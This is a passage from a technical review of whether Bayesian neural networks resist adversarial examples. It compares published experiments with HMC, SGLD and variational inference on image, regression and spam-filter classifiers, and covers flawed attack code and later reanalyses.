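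Suppose a prediction counts as confident if its probability is above 0.9 or below 0.1. The classifier's output is continuous, so its prediction stays confident and correct in a small ball around each training example. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires $I$ to exceed $H(0.1) = 0.33$. Since $H(\bar p) \geq I$, the averaged probability there must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is not confident.

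The result depends on Gal and Smith's definition of an adversarial example, which requires the classifier to make a confident prediction. An attack that lowers the predicted probability of spam from 0.98 to 0.45 does not count, although a filter with a threshold of one half would let the message through. The theorem therefore protects a classifier that can decline to answer. It also puts no lower limit on the size of the balls, so tiny changes might be enough to make the classifier unsure. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that any network meets their conditions, and Carbone and colleagues doubt that anyone could check the required invariances in practice.

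Gal and Smith tested the idea on 5,000 synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, generated so that they could compute each image's probability. They sampled a network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which gives the weights a random push, follows them across the posterior as if they were a rolling ball, and then accepts or rejects the point where they end up. HMC is much slower than SGLD but usually more accurate.

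With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, an iterative gradient attack changed 14% of the HMC ensemble's labels, and random noise of the same size changed 10%. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% and noise changed 3%. At 0.2 per pixel, the attack changed 32% of the ensemble's labels and 97% of the ordinary network's. However, the attack drew a new posterior sample for each gradient, so it followed a noisy estimate of the average. The ensemble was also more sensitive to random noise than the ordinary network.

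### Experiments with more accurate posteriors

Bortolussi and colleagues checked the cancellation directly on a regression problem with two features, where all the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. They trained networks with one hidden layer and measured the average size of the gradient at 70 points, both in the direction across the line and in the direction along it. The HMC figures below are for assumed observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

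| Hidden units | HMC, across the line | Ordinary training, across | HMC, along the line | Ordinary training, along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.434 | 1.196 | 1.553 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.261 | 1.203 | 1.544 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 1.199 | 1.526 |

The gradient across the line is much smaller with HMC, and it is smallest in the widest network, as the theory predicts. It also shrinks with width under ordinary training, so part of the effect does not require a posterior. When the assumed noise was lower, the posterior was narrower and the HMC gradients across the line were mostly larger.

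On images, Carbone and colleagues compared HMC with variational inference (VI), which draws weights from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior. Their HMC network for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 1,024 units. For 1,000 test images from each dataset, the components of the mean gradient shrank as more sampled networks were averaged and settled near zero by about 100 networks. The gradients of single networks were far from zero.

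They then attacked ensembles of networks with one hidden layer, using 250 posterior samples, 500 images and changes of 0.1 per pixel. For comparison, they moved every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction. The table gives accuracy after the attack and after the random change.

| Dataset and method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
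| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

In three of the four rows, random changes did more damage than either gradient attack. Carbone and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the gradients had vanished, but it also means that the gradient attacks missed permitted inputs that were more harmful. The worst permitted input does at least as much damage as a random one, so the first ensemble's accuracy under the best possible attack is at most 85%, well below the 97% measured with PGD.

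FGSM and PGD did work against ordinary networks and against ensembles of independently trained ones. Carbone and colleagues conclude from this that averaging alone is not enough to protect a classifier. They also expect that training each network on a different random resample of the data would not help, because the networks would then vary along the surface instead of across it.

Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 posterior samples and added the stronger optimisation attack of Carlini and Wagner (CW). They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST.

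| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| MNIST, VI | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary training | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| FashionMNIST, VI | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

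These figures are more believable because PGD now does more damage than FGSM in every row. HMC is still the most robust method by far on MNIST, but it misclassifies 8.6% of clean digits, compared with 1.6% after ordinary training. Both studies used the plain mean of the members' loss gradients, which is not the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Feng and colleagues later re-examined this evidence.

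The claim that accuracy and robustness rise together comes from a comparison of more than 1,000 networks with different widths, depths and training settings. Carbone and colleagues measured how far FGSM changed each network's predicted probabilities. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones were also more robust, and wider networks tended to be more robust. At high accuracy, ordinary networks showed the opposite relation between accuracy and robustness, as did VI networks, though less clearly.

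This correlation is within one method. Across methods, the table with clean accuracies shows the usual trade-off, where HMC is the most robust and the least accurate on clean images. Accuracy may also reflect something else, such as whether the sampler has had time to explore the posterior. Attack strengths differed across the three methods, so the comparison supports a trend within each method but not a ranking of the methods.

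### Attacks that do not need gradients

An attacker can still search by trial and error when the gradient vanishes. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random changes to the input within the permitted limit and scores each by the loss it causes. It then keeps the changes that cause higher loss, combines them, randomly alters some of the results and repeats.

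Against HMC ensembles on MNIST, PGD left accuracy at about 95%. The genetic algorithm was up to 40% more effective, and on FashionMNIST the improvement reached 30%. The HMC ensembles were still more robust than ordinary networks usually are. An attack computed on an ordinary network trained to imitate the ensemble also did considerably more damage than PGD on MNIST. That a transferred attack beat a direct one suggests that the ensemble's own gradient was a poor guide for the attack. PGD took only five steps in these tests, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference.

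Cruder approximations of the posterior gave less protection. Accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell to about 10% for SWAG, a low-compute method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. This agrees with the theorem, which assumes the exact posterior, and suggests that running SGLD for only a few passes may also give less protection.

Bortolussi and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion because their ensembles also resisted ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. But ZOO is a poor test of whether harmful inputs exist. It estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the losses, so it should fail wherever the true gradient is uninformative. Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of attack did no better than PGD against HMC ensembles on MNIST, while the genetic algorithm did much better.

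### Five samples instead of the whole posterior

The Madrid group's spam filters averaged five posterior samples, far fewer than the 50 or 250 in these experiments. Suppose a component of the gradient has mean zero and standard deviation $s$ across the posterior. The mean of $K$ independent samples then has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{K}$, which is about 6% of $s$ with 250 samples, 14% with 50, and 45% with five. The standard deviation would be larger for correlated samples from one SGLD run.

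FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it takes a full-size step even when averaging leaves only a tiny gradient. In the two-feature model, suppose five samples have slopes $c = 10, -4, 8, -6$ and $7$. Their root mean square is 7.3 and their mean is 3, so averaging leaves about 41% of the typical size. At the input $(1, 0)$, all five samples give the true class a probability of 0.88. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, FGSM against the average lowers both features and reaches $(0.6, -0.4)$.

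| Classifier | Input after the attack | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, $c = 10$ | $(0.6, -0.4)$ | 0.06 |
| Average of the five | $(0.6, -0.4)$ | 0.45 |
| Average of the five, second feature moved the wrong way | $(0.6, 0.4)$ | 0.72 |
| Average over the whole posterior | $(0.6, 0)$ | 0.77 |

Averaging five samples works much better than using one, but the classifier still makes a mistake. Averaging over the whole posterior makes the gradient in the second feature zero, so FGSM does not change that feature and the prediction stays correct.

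The third row shows when a leftover gradient is harmless. The leftover varies randomly from one set of posterior samples to another, so an attacker who has five different samples would get the sign of the second feature right only half the time. But an attacker who has the defender's own five samples gets it right every time, because the classifier in use is the average of those five and the attacker can compute its gradient exactly.

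The small gradients left after averaging also add up over many pixels. Suppose the score is roughly linear near an image with 784 pixels, and each sample's slopes are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, FGSM lowers the score of a single sample by about 6.3. Against an average of $K$ samples, the reduction is about $6.3/\sqrt{K}$, which is 2.8 for five samples and 0.4 for 250. An image with a score of 2 would still be classified correctly after the attack on 250 samples, but not after the attack on five. The attack on five would lower each member's score by nearly the same amount, between about 2.3 and 3.3 in most cases, so all five would misclassify the image. An attack computed against five other samples would typically shift the average score of these five by only 0.1.

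In this linear picture, averaging five samples forces the attacker to make changes about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as large. Averaging does not shrink any part of the gradient that all the samples share. Real image networks probably share part of their gradients, because they learn many of the same features.

Ordinary training with an L2 penalty might also defend the classifier, with less computation. In the two-feature model, it would set $c$ to zero, because no other value fits the data better. This point estimate would give the attacked input $(0.6, -0.4)$ a probability of 0.77, which matches the average over the whole posterior and is better than the average of five samples. A deep network has no single weight that controls the slope across the surface, so the penalty might work less well there.

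Training on attacked images also violates the proof's assumption that there is no data off the surface, because the simulated attacks place labelled examples there. These examples make each network flatter in the attacked directions, so the classifier can resist an attack even if its members' gradients do not cancel.

### Why the theorem does not apply to the spam filters

A logistic spam filter is not a wide network, and with a clean accuracy of 0.931 it is far from zero loss. Its linear form also rules out general cancellation of gradients across the posterior. The gradient of the score is the list of word weights $w$ for every email, so the mean gradient over the posterior is the list of mean weights $\bar w$. If $\bar w$ were zero, the filter's average score would be the same for every email.

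Words that never appear in the training mail do behave as the theorem describes. The weight of such a word keeps its prior, which has a mean of zero, so inserting the word could change the score under each sample considerably but would leave the average score unchanged. But a spammer has no reason to insert such a word. He wants good words, and the training data determine their weights well, so those weights vary little between samples.

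The group's spammer also tries every permitted change instead of following a gradient, so a vanishing gradient would not stop him, including when he attacks the neural spam filter. Averaging could still help that filter if its sampled weights gave different predictions for unusual combinations of words, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

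## Tests in which the attack targets the averaged prediction

An attacker trying to fool an averaged classifier must choose which gradient to follow. The gradient of a single posterior sample takes the least computation, but using it can make a weak defence look strong.

Suppose a classifier averages over a very large number of posterior samples, and its score is roughly linear near an image with 784 pixels. Across the posterior, the slope for each pixel has a mean of magnitude 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.1 takes one FGSM step against one sample and lowers that sample's score by about 6.4. But the sample's slope has the same sign as the mean slope for only 58% of the pixels, so the mean score falls by just 0.25. Averaging the slopes of several samples before taking the sign would lower the mean score further.

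| Samples averaged | Pixels moved in the right direction | Fall in the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 84% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.50 |
| Whole posterior | 100% | 1.57 |

A tester who used one sample would conclude that an attack barely changes the averaged prediction, although a permitted change does six times as much damage.

PGD can reduce this problem by drawing a new sample at every step, because the errors of successive steps partly cancel. How well this works depends on the step size. In the example above, steps of a quarter of the limit eventually move the pixels, on average, only 47% of the way to their worst values. Steps of a twentieth of the limit move them 87% of the way, but this takes a few hundred iterations.

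The attacker should also follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, rather than the mean of the individual samples' loss gradients, which Vadera and colleagues used.

### The reanalysis of Adv-BNN

In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed Adv-BNN, which combines adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network. It learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight and averages the predictions of several networks sampled from these distributions. Liu and colleagues reported that it was more robust than an adversarially trained network with fixed weights, but each step of their PGD attack used the gradient of one randomly sampled network rather than the gradient of the averaged prediction.

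Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test on STL-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with the published code and trained models. He averaged 40 draws for each prediction and ran each attack for 150 steps, beyond which more steps made no difference. He then replaced the gradient from a single draw with the mean gradient over several draws. He also adjusted the training settings of the point estimate, which made it more robust than the baseline Liu and colleagues had reported. The table gives accuracy for two limits on the change per pixel.

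| Classifier and attack | Clean | Limit 0.035 | Limit 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate, ordinary PGD | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradient | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN retrained with the averaged attack, averaged gradient | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Adv-BNN beat the tuned point estimate by 7 points at the smaller limit and 10 at the larger one under the original attack, but was 0.3 and 2.2 points worse under the corrected attack. Retraining Adv-BNN with the stronger attack put it slightly ahead again, by 0.6 and 2.6 points, though Zimmermann accepts that the choice of training settings could explain such a small margin. Adv-BNN also lost its 6-point lead on clean images after retraining.

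His attack still used the mean of the loss gradients, so an attack on the averaged prediction might lower the Bayesian figures further. The comparison covers only one dataset, because he found problems in the published code for the others. But both networks trained on attacked images, so the comparison nearly isolates the benefit of adding a distribution over weights to adversarial training, which was almost zero on this dataset.

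### Four inference methods under direct attack

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind in *Attacking Bayes*. They examined Bayesian networks trained only on clean images, with four ways of approximating the posterior:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC),
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time,
- parameter-space variational inference (PSVI), which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight,
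- function-space variational inference (FSVI), which fits a distribution to the network's outputs instead.

SGLD was not among them, and HMC is its closest relative.

The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. Each gradient was computed from the loss of the mean prediction over 10 posterior samples, while the final prediction averaged over 100. PGD took 40 steps. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were ResNet-18s, and the others were small convolutional networks. The table gives accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD.

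| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 / 21.4 / 0.6 | 92.3 / 32.8 / 6.7 | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 / 10.2 / 0.5 | 93.0 / 18.5 / 5.4 | 94.1 / 26.5 / 4.2 |
| PSVI | 99.2 / 2.6 / 0.6 | 92.6 / 14.0 / 5.5 | 94.8 / 37.2 / 5.3 |
| FSVI | 99.3 / 41.9 / 0.6 | 92.6 / 23.9 / 5.5 | 93.5 / 43.9 / 5.2 |
| Point estimate | 99.3 / 37.2 / 1.1 | 92.3 / 34.7 / 8.0 | 93.5 / 24.0 / 4.7 |

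PGD reduced every network's accuracy to below 10%, the level of random guessing. On the two greyscale datasets, the point estimate did slightly better than every Bayesian method. Standard limits on pixel changes are large enough to defeat any undefended network, so they could hide a modest benefit. Feng and colleagues therefore also tried smaller limits with the two variational methods. Accuracy under these smaller limits depended heavily on the random seed and the training settings, and the Bayesian networks had no clear advantage.

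The FGSM figures are a poor guide to robustness, since on MNIST they range from 2.6% to 41.9% for networks that PGD defeats equally. This weakens the evidence from Deng and colleagues, who tested their Langevin-type sampler with FGSM alone. They found no significant difference between methods under weak attacks, but under stronger ones ordinary training lost accuracy fastest, dropout did better, and the sampling methods did best. At its strongest setting, their attack could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey. A classifier that still does well at that setting does so mainly because FGSM is a weak attack.

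The HMC runs are a less certain test of the theory of vanishing gradients, which requires thorough exploration of the posterior. The appendix describes a run on 10,000 MNIST images that kept 100 samples, each after 20 steps of size 0.001. With the sampler's usual scaling, a weight that the data do not constrain moves about 0.02 per sample, or roughly 0.2 over the whole run. If the prior had a standard deviation of 1, as in the PSVI runs, the sampler covered only a small part of that weight's range. The appendix also gives this network's accuracy as about 96%, which does not match the 99.3% in the main results. Feng and colleagues say that they dispute the earlier experiments, not the mathematics. Their result shows that HMC at this scale does not protect a classifier, and the practical question for SGLD is also whether sampling at this scale protects one.

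### Errors in earlier tests

Feng and colleagues also reran earlier studies that had claimed robustness and released their code. These included work by Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues, whose networks had seemed almost immune to gradient attacks. The code for that work contained three problems.

The first was the use of the plain mean of the loss gradients.

The second problem was a repeated softmax. A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax, but standard attack software expects raw scores and applies the softmax again. With ten classes, the loss is then 1.46 for a prediction that is certain and correct and 2.46 for one that is certain and wrong, instead of zero and infinity. The attack therefore has to maximize a much flatter loss.

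The third was numerical. If two classes have scores 200 apart, the losing class gets a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the attack stops, even though a more precise calculation would still give a direction. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

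| MNIST network | FGSM, reported | FGSM, rerun | PGD, reported | PGD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| PSVI | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The corrections do not account for the whole drop, because the reruns also allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, whereas Carbone and colleagues had allowed 0.1. Both groups used 0.1 on FashionMNIST, which makes it a fairer comparison. Carbone and colleagues reported 82.6% for HMC under PGD, and Feng and colleagues measured 6.7% on their own HMC network. It is hard to attribute a gap of 76 points to the difference between the two networks alone.

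The same faults affected the attack code that Wicker and colleagues published with their work on certified networks. Feng and colleagues report that an HMC network had 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST images attacked with this code, but about 6% with the corrected code. The certified accuracies do not depend on any attack, so this criticism does not affect them.

A third rerun tested a regularisation method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Their attack targeted one randomly chosen sample, and their code set PGD's step size to 100,000 for pixels between 0 and 1, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its permitted range. At a perturbation limit of 0.16, fixing these errors lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 24.0% under FGSM and from 11.4% to 4.2% under PGD.

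The reruns did not include Vadera and colleagues' SGLD ensembles or any of the Madrid group's experiments, so the only attack on SGLD samples to show a similar collapse is Palacci and Hess's, in which accuracy fell to 1.8% for their short runs.

For future tests, Feng and colleagues recommend checking whether gradients shrink to zero and raising the limit on input changes until the classifier fails. If it withstands implausibly large changes, the attack is probably broken. They also suggest attacking a single fixed network with weights sampled from the posterior, to test whether averaging keeps the attack from finding a direction that would still do harm.

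### Whether uncertainty flags altered inputs

A defender could accept some wrong predictions if the classifier assigned them high uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged prediction, rejected the most uncertain images first, and measured accuracy on the rest. They then averaged that accuracy over all rejection rates from 0 to 99%.

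If every clean image is classified correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, a detector that rejects at random scores 50%. They give 87.5% as the score of a perfect detector and 12.5% as the worst possible, on the assumption that accuracy changes linearly with the share rejected. It doesn't. After a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of all images, with $r$ below one half, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$, and the average over all rejection rates is

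$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5}{1-r}\,dr + 0.5 = 0.847.$$

The exact limits are therefore about 84.7% and 15.3%.

The attacks were PGD and PGD+, a two-stage version of PGD. The second stage starts from the altered image and takes 40 more steps to make the classifier more certain.

| Method, MNIST | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
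| PSVI | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |

FSVI scored 88.5%, which is above the limit for a perfect detector, because it classified some FGSM images correctly. Under PGD, three of the four methods did much worse than random rejection, which means they were more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. PGD is designed only to cause wrong answers, but it had this effect because it keeps raising the loss, which pushes images past the decision boundary and deep into the wrong class.

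HMC still beat random rejection on MNIST, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that detection fails for all methods is too strong. But on FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41.3% under PGD+, which is worse than random. HMC therefore seems to keep some useful disagreement between samples, but not enough to rely on. These results matter for the SGLD detector of Wang and colleagues, who tested it only on attacks aimed at one sample.

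Feng and colleagues also reran a 2018 study by Smith and Gal, separate from the pair's theoretical paper, which had reported that dropout networks could detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. The study's code normalised each group of images by that group's own statistics, which could help the detector tell the groups apart. It also clipped noisy images to values between 0 and 1 although the pixels ran up to 255, so the noisy images all looked alike. Once Feng and colleagues had fixed these faults and the repeated softmax, detection was no better than chance. Some gradients still shrank during the attack, so they first attacked the network with dropout switched off and then continued the attack against its uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

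Another test examined attacks on a classifier's ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. Half the images came from a different dataset, and the attacker altered only those, to make the classifier more certain about them. When CIFAR-10 was mixed with photographs of house numbers, the scores of all three methods tested fell from about 78–81% to 15.3%, the worst possible, because the methods rejected every CIFAR-10 image before any house-number photograph.

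### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

A Bayesian model outputs a distribution, and an attacker may want to change more than its most probable class. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) developed attacks for this case in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. Naveiro and Ríos Insua are from the Madrid group.

Their first attack moves a point prediction to a chosen target. Let $\mu(x')$ be the mean of some quantity under the predictive distribution at the altered input $x'$, and let $G^*$ be the target. The attacker minimises $(\mu(x') - G^*)^2$, whose gradient is

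$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)\,\nabla\mu(x').$$

Both factors are averages over the posterior, and the method estimates each from separate draws. If the attacker used the same draws for both, the errors in the two estimates would be correlated and their product would be wrong on average.

The second attack chooses a whole target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it to the prediction. Its gradient is

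$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_\beta[\nabla_{x'}\, p(y \mid x', \beta)]}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[p(y \mid x', \beta)]}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ is an average over the posterior. When $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong class, this is the gradient for a targeted attack on the average. A ratio of two estimates is biased when each comes from a few draws. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by adding randomly chosen corrections computed from larger samples. An attacker who has the five fixed posterior samples of a spam filter wouldn't need this, because the average over those five is exactly the classifier in use.

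They tested both attacks on Bayesian linear regressions for three public datasets and limited the Euclidean length of the change. The target of the point attack was double the predicted value, relative to the average in the training data. The target of the distribution attack was twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table gives the remaining distance to the target, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

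| Dataset | Point attack: limit 0 / 0.2 / 0.5 | Distribution attack: limit 0 / 0.2 / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 / 4.07 / 1.39 | 20.0 / 11.3 / 8.4 |
| Building energy use | 5.96 / 4.94 / 3.52 | 31.5 / 24.4 / 15.8 |
| California house prices | 2.27 / 0.36 / 0.03 | 4.0 / 0.8 / 0.9 |

The posterior of these regressions has an exact formula, so their vulnerability cannot be due to poor sampling. As with the logistic spam filter, averaging does not make the gradients of a linear model cancel.

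Variance was harder to manipulate. In a synthetic example with 1,000 observations, almost all the predictive variance came from noise in the data, which no change to the input can affect. With only 10 observations, the attacker could raise the variance by moving the input away from the training data.

A small neural network that predicted wine quality with three hidden units was also vulnerable. An accurate sampling method related to HMC drew the samples from its posterior. The attack simulated a winery reporting slightly false measurements to a rating agency. Changing the measurements by a vector of length 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from nearly zero to over 0.9.

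Arce and colleagues attacked the entropy of the predictions from a variational digit classifier with two hidden layers of ten units. Before the attack, the network was confident about digits and unsure about letters. Image changes with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly erased that difference. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, such a change is only 0.018 per pixel, far below the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. Making the network unsure about digits was easier than making it confident about letters.

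### Images made to fool another network

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained variational Bayesian networks and an ordinary convolutional network on German traffic signs and on satellite images of aircraft. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.10, the ordinary network's accuracy on traffic signs fell to 2.4%, while the Bayesian networks' accuracy was 73% to 79%. On the aircraft images, accuracy was 1.8% for the ordinary network and 21% to 28% for the Bayesian networks.

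However, they computed every altered image against the ordinary network, so the Bayesian networks faced only transferred attacks, even in the tests labelled white-box. On traffic signs, FGSM did less damage than PGD to the ordinary network, leaving 28.8% accuracy, but more to the Bayesian ones, leaving 53% to 60%. This pattern is typical of transferred attacks, because PGD fits its changes closely to the network it attacks, and they lose some of their effect on another network.

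The experiment also needed a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start. That network would also have resisted some of the images, and only resistance beyond that could be evidence for the posterior. Networks in which only the final classifying part was Bayesian did nearly as well on traffic signs as fully Bayesian ones, which suggests that the difference would have been small. One of the methods tested, Bayes by Backprop, is the same as PSVI in *Attacking Bayes*, where PGD reduced its accuracy to about 5% or less, although on other datasets.

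An attacker can also use posterior samples to craft adversarial images that transfer to other networks. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew the samples with cyclical SGLD, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The high rate moves the weights to a new region of the posterior, and the algorithm adds noise and stores samples while the rate is low. Five cycles gave 15 samples. The targets were separately trained ordinary networks with the same architecture as the source, and the attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255. The table shows how many images the targets misclassified after the attack, out of those they had classified correctly before it.

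| Source of the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Training passes, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 78.0% | 57.9% | 130 |
| Two ordinary networks | 85.2% | 75.1% | 260 |
| 15 samples from cyclical SGLD | 93.4% | 90.8% | 225 |
| Five ordinary networks | 95.0% | 93.3% | 650 |
| 15 ordinary networks | 98.0% | 98.5% | 1,950 |

The attack took 50 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, and used one weight sample per step. It therefore averaged over samples across steps instead of within each step, and it still transferred well.

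To test attacks by someone who did not know the target's architecture, Gubri and colleagues combined samples from four other architectures. On ImageNet, these attacks succeeded on 80% to 96% of the images, depending on the target, compared with 51% to 82% for attacks that used one ordinary network per architecture. The gain was small for two older CIFAR-10 networks, where using samples raised the success rate from 56% to 60% on one and from 53% to 56% on the other.

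### Attackers who do not know the weights

The defenders can reply that all the direct attacks assume more access than a real attacker is likely to have. A spammer rarely has a filter's weights, and a defender with a posterior can keep drawing new ones. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018), which presents another Langevin-based defence, explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot see the random numbers the defence uses.

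The reply is somewhat persuasive, because an attack on five known samples is much less effective if the defender replaces them with five others. Keeping the samples secret therefore protects a classifier to the extent that they have different weaknesses.

An attacker who treats the unknown weights as a draw from the posterior should minimise the expected probability of the true class, which Gubri and colleagues point out is the predictive average. The attacker can train his own samples and attack their average prediction without seeing the defender's samples. The high transfer rates on ImageNet suggest that networks trained on the same data share many weaknesses.

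Giving the attacker less data reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Arce and colleagues repeated their wine attack with limited knowledge, aiming for a predicted value of 3. An attacker who did not know the architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. The remaining error was 0.73 with a third of the training data, 0.43 with only the seven most useful of the eleven measurements, and 1.36 with the seven least useful. They call this last attack reasonably effective, but if the starting prediction was about 1.4, as in their main wine example, the attack moved it only 15% of the way to the target. Hiding which features matter may therefore help more than hiding the weights. They list secrecy as one of several partial remedies.

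Redrawing the samples can help a spammer. Suppose an altered message fools each posterior sample with probability 0.3, and treat the average of five samples as a majority vote. A fresh set of five lets the message through 16% of the time. If the filter always uses the same five, resending a blocked message doesn't help. If it redraws them for each message, a spammer who sends ten copies has an 83% chance of getting at least one through.

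None of these transfer tests attacked an SGLD average trained on attacked data. Gubri and colleagues used undefended point estimates as targets, and Feng and colleagues left transferred attacks on Bayesian networks for future work. The test closest to the Madrid group's setting would be to train two such averages separately and use attacks built against one to attack the other.

### Recent tests from 2025 and 2026

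Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, accept that Bayesian models are not robust by default and return to training on attacked data. They fitted convolutional networks for classifying digits, using variational inference instead of SGLD, and allowed the attack to change each image by a total length of 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. All the networks in the table average over a posterior, so they differ only in their training data.

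| Training data | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with added noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| A mixture of several random attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Averaging over sampled weights gave 6% accuracy under attack when the training data included no attacked examples. Adding random attacks to training raised this to about 70% without reducing accuracy on clean data, which supports the Madrid group's decision to randomise the attacks it simulates. The model in the second row was trained on one-step attacks without noise, so it is a weak substitute for one adversarially trained with PGD.

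The undefended network scored 0.53 under PGD+, much higher than under PGD, because this version of PGD+ used half of its 50 steps to target uncertainty. It was designed to defeat a detector, so it may be a poor test of accuracy.

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) again attacks samples individually, running FGSM against each of 100 posterior samples on a small breast cancer dataset and pooling the outcomes. A horseshoe-type prior produced the fewest unsafe results and a Gaussian prior the most. The test measures how fragile the individual networks are under different priors, but it cannot show whether their average would resist an attack, because none of the attacks targets the averaged prediction.
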